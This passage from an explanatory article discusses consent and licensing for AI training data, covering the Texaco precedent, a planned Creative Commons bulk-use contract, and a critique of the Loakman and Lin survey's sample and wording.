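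Sag's point also leaves the moral question open. If a developer can't ask a billion people for permission, it may follow that the developer can train without asking, or that it should use less data. People usually accept the first conclusion only when the benefit is large and the imposition on each person is small. Supporters of unlicensed training think AI meets both conditions, but many illustrators would dispute that the imposition is small.

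Open-culture groups worry instead that a voluntary standard may become a legal one. The Open Source Initiative has this concern on behalf of small developers. In the Like Company case, the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, urged the EU's court to be cautious and warned that a rash ruling could push Europe towards an economy in which every use needs a licence. Such a rule would affect researchers as well as chatbot developers. A sociologist using a program to study how reporters write about immigration in 50,000 newspaper articles would need permission from every paper, including any that might dislike her findings.

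This can happen under American law. In the Texaco case, the appeals court counted lost licence fees against the company partly because publishers had already set up a convenient way to pay for photocopies. That court's decisions bind Judge Stein. The more often AI companies buy licences, the easier it is for a publisher to argue that an established market exists and that unlicensed training harms it. Open-only training adds much less to this risk than paid licensing does, because it involves no payment. The groups still have reason to worry about how people describe it. If developers say they use open data because anything else would be theft, legislators may believe them and apply the same rule to the sociologist.

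Creative Commons tries to avoid this by asking developers to sign a contract rather than seek permission. Hollich says it is drafting a standard contract for developers who take a whole collection in bulk, with public tests planned for early 2027. The first users would be institutions that hold openly licensed and public-domain works. The contract might get libraries some support from the companies that use them most. It would also put conditions on the bulk supply of public-domain works, and some advocates of open data want libraries to stop imposing such conditions.

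### A survey of the public and AI practitioners

In the survey *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), 90% of the public and 64% of AI practitioners opposed training on copyrighted material without consent, while 4% of the public and 31% of practitioners supported it.

They asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, whether companies should be able to train models on "publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". The question didn't mention copyright, and some respondents may have been thinking about privacy, for instance family photographs on Facebook, rather than authors' rights.

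Loakman and Lin's sample was small and not random. They recruited people in 2025 through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. After removing practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, they had 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners from academia and industry. Most lived in Europe, more than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. The 64% is about 49 of the 76 practitioners. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true figure could easily be 11 points higher or lower.

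The respondents also seem to have been unusually pessimistic about AI. Only 10% of the public group and 33% of the practitioners expected its long-term effect to be good, compared with 17% of the public and 56% of experts in an earlier and much larger American survey by the Pew Research Center. The gap between 90% and 4% is so wide that a better sample would probably still find most people opposed, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

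The survey's wording makes the result less useful to supporters of open-only training than it first appears. A lecture posted on YouTube under CC BY is publicly available data, but its maker probably never gave explicit informed consent to AI training. Someone who answered "no" and meant it literally would object to the Common Pile, which contains transcripts of such videos. The result supports an opt-in rule with a specific question about AI better than it supports treating an open licence as enough. Respondents also weren't asked whether they would accept a weaker chatbot in exchange, though more than half of the public group used chatbots in their free time.

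Loakman and Lin give Olmo, a language model trained on Dolma, as an example of a model built from ethically collected data. But Dolma's open licence covers the compilation, not the web pages inside it. If researchers who study attitudes to consent can misjudge whether a model respects it, a legislator who hears that a model uses "open data" is likely to do the same.
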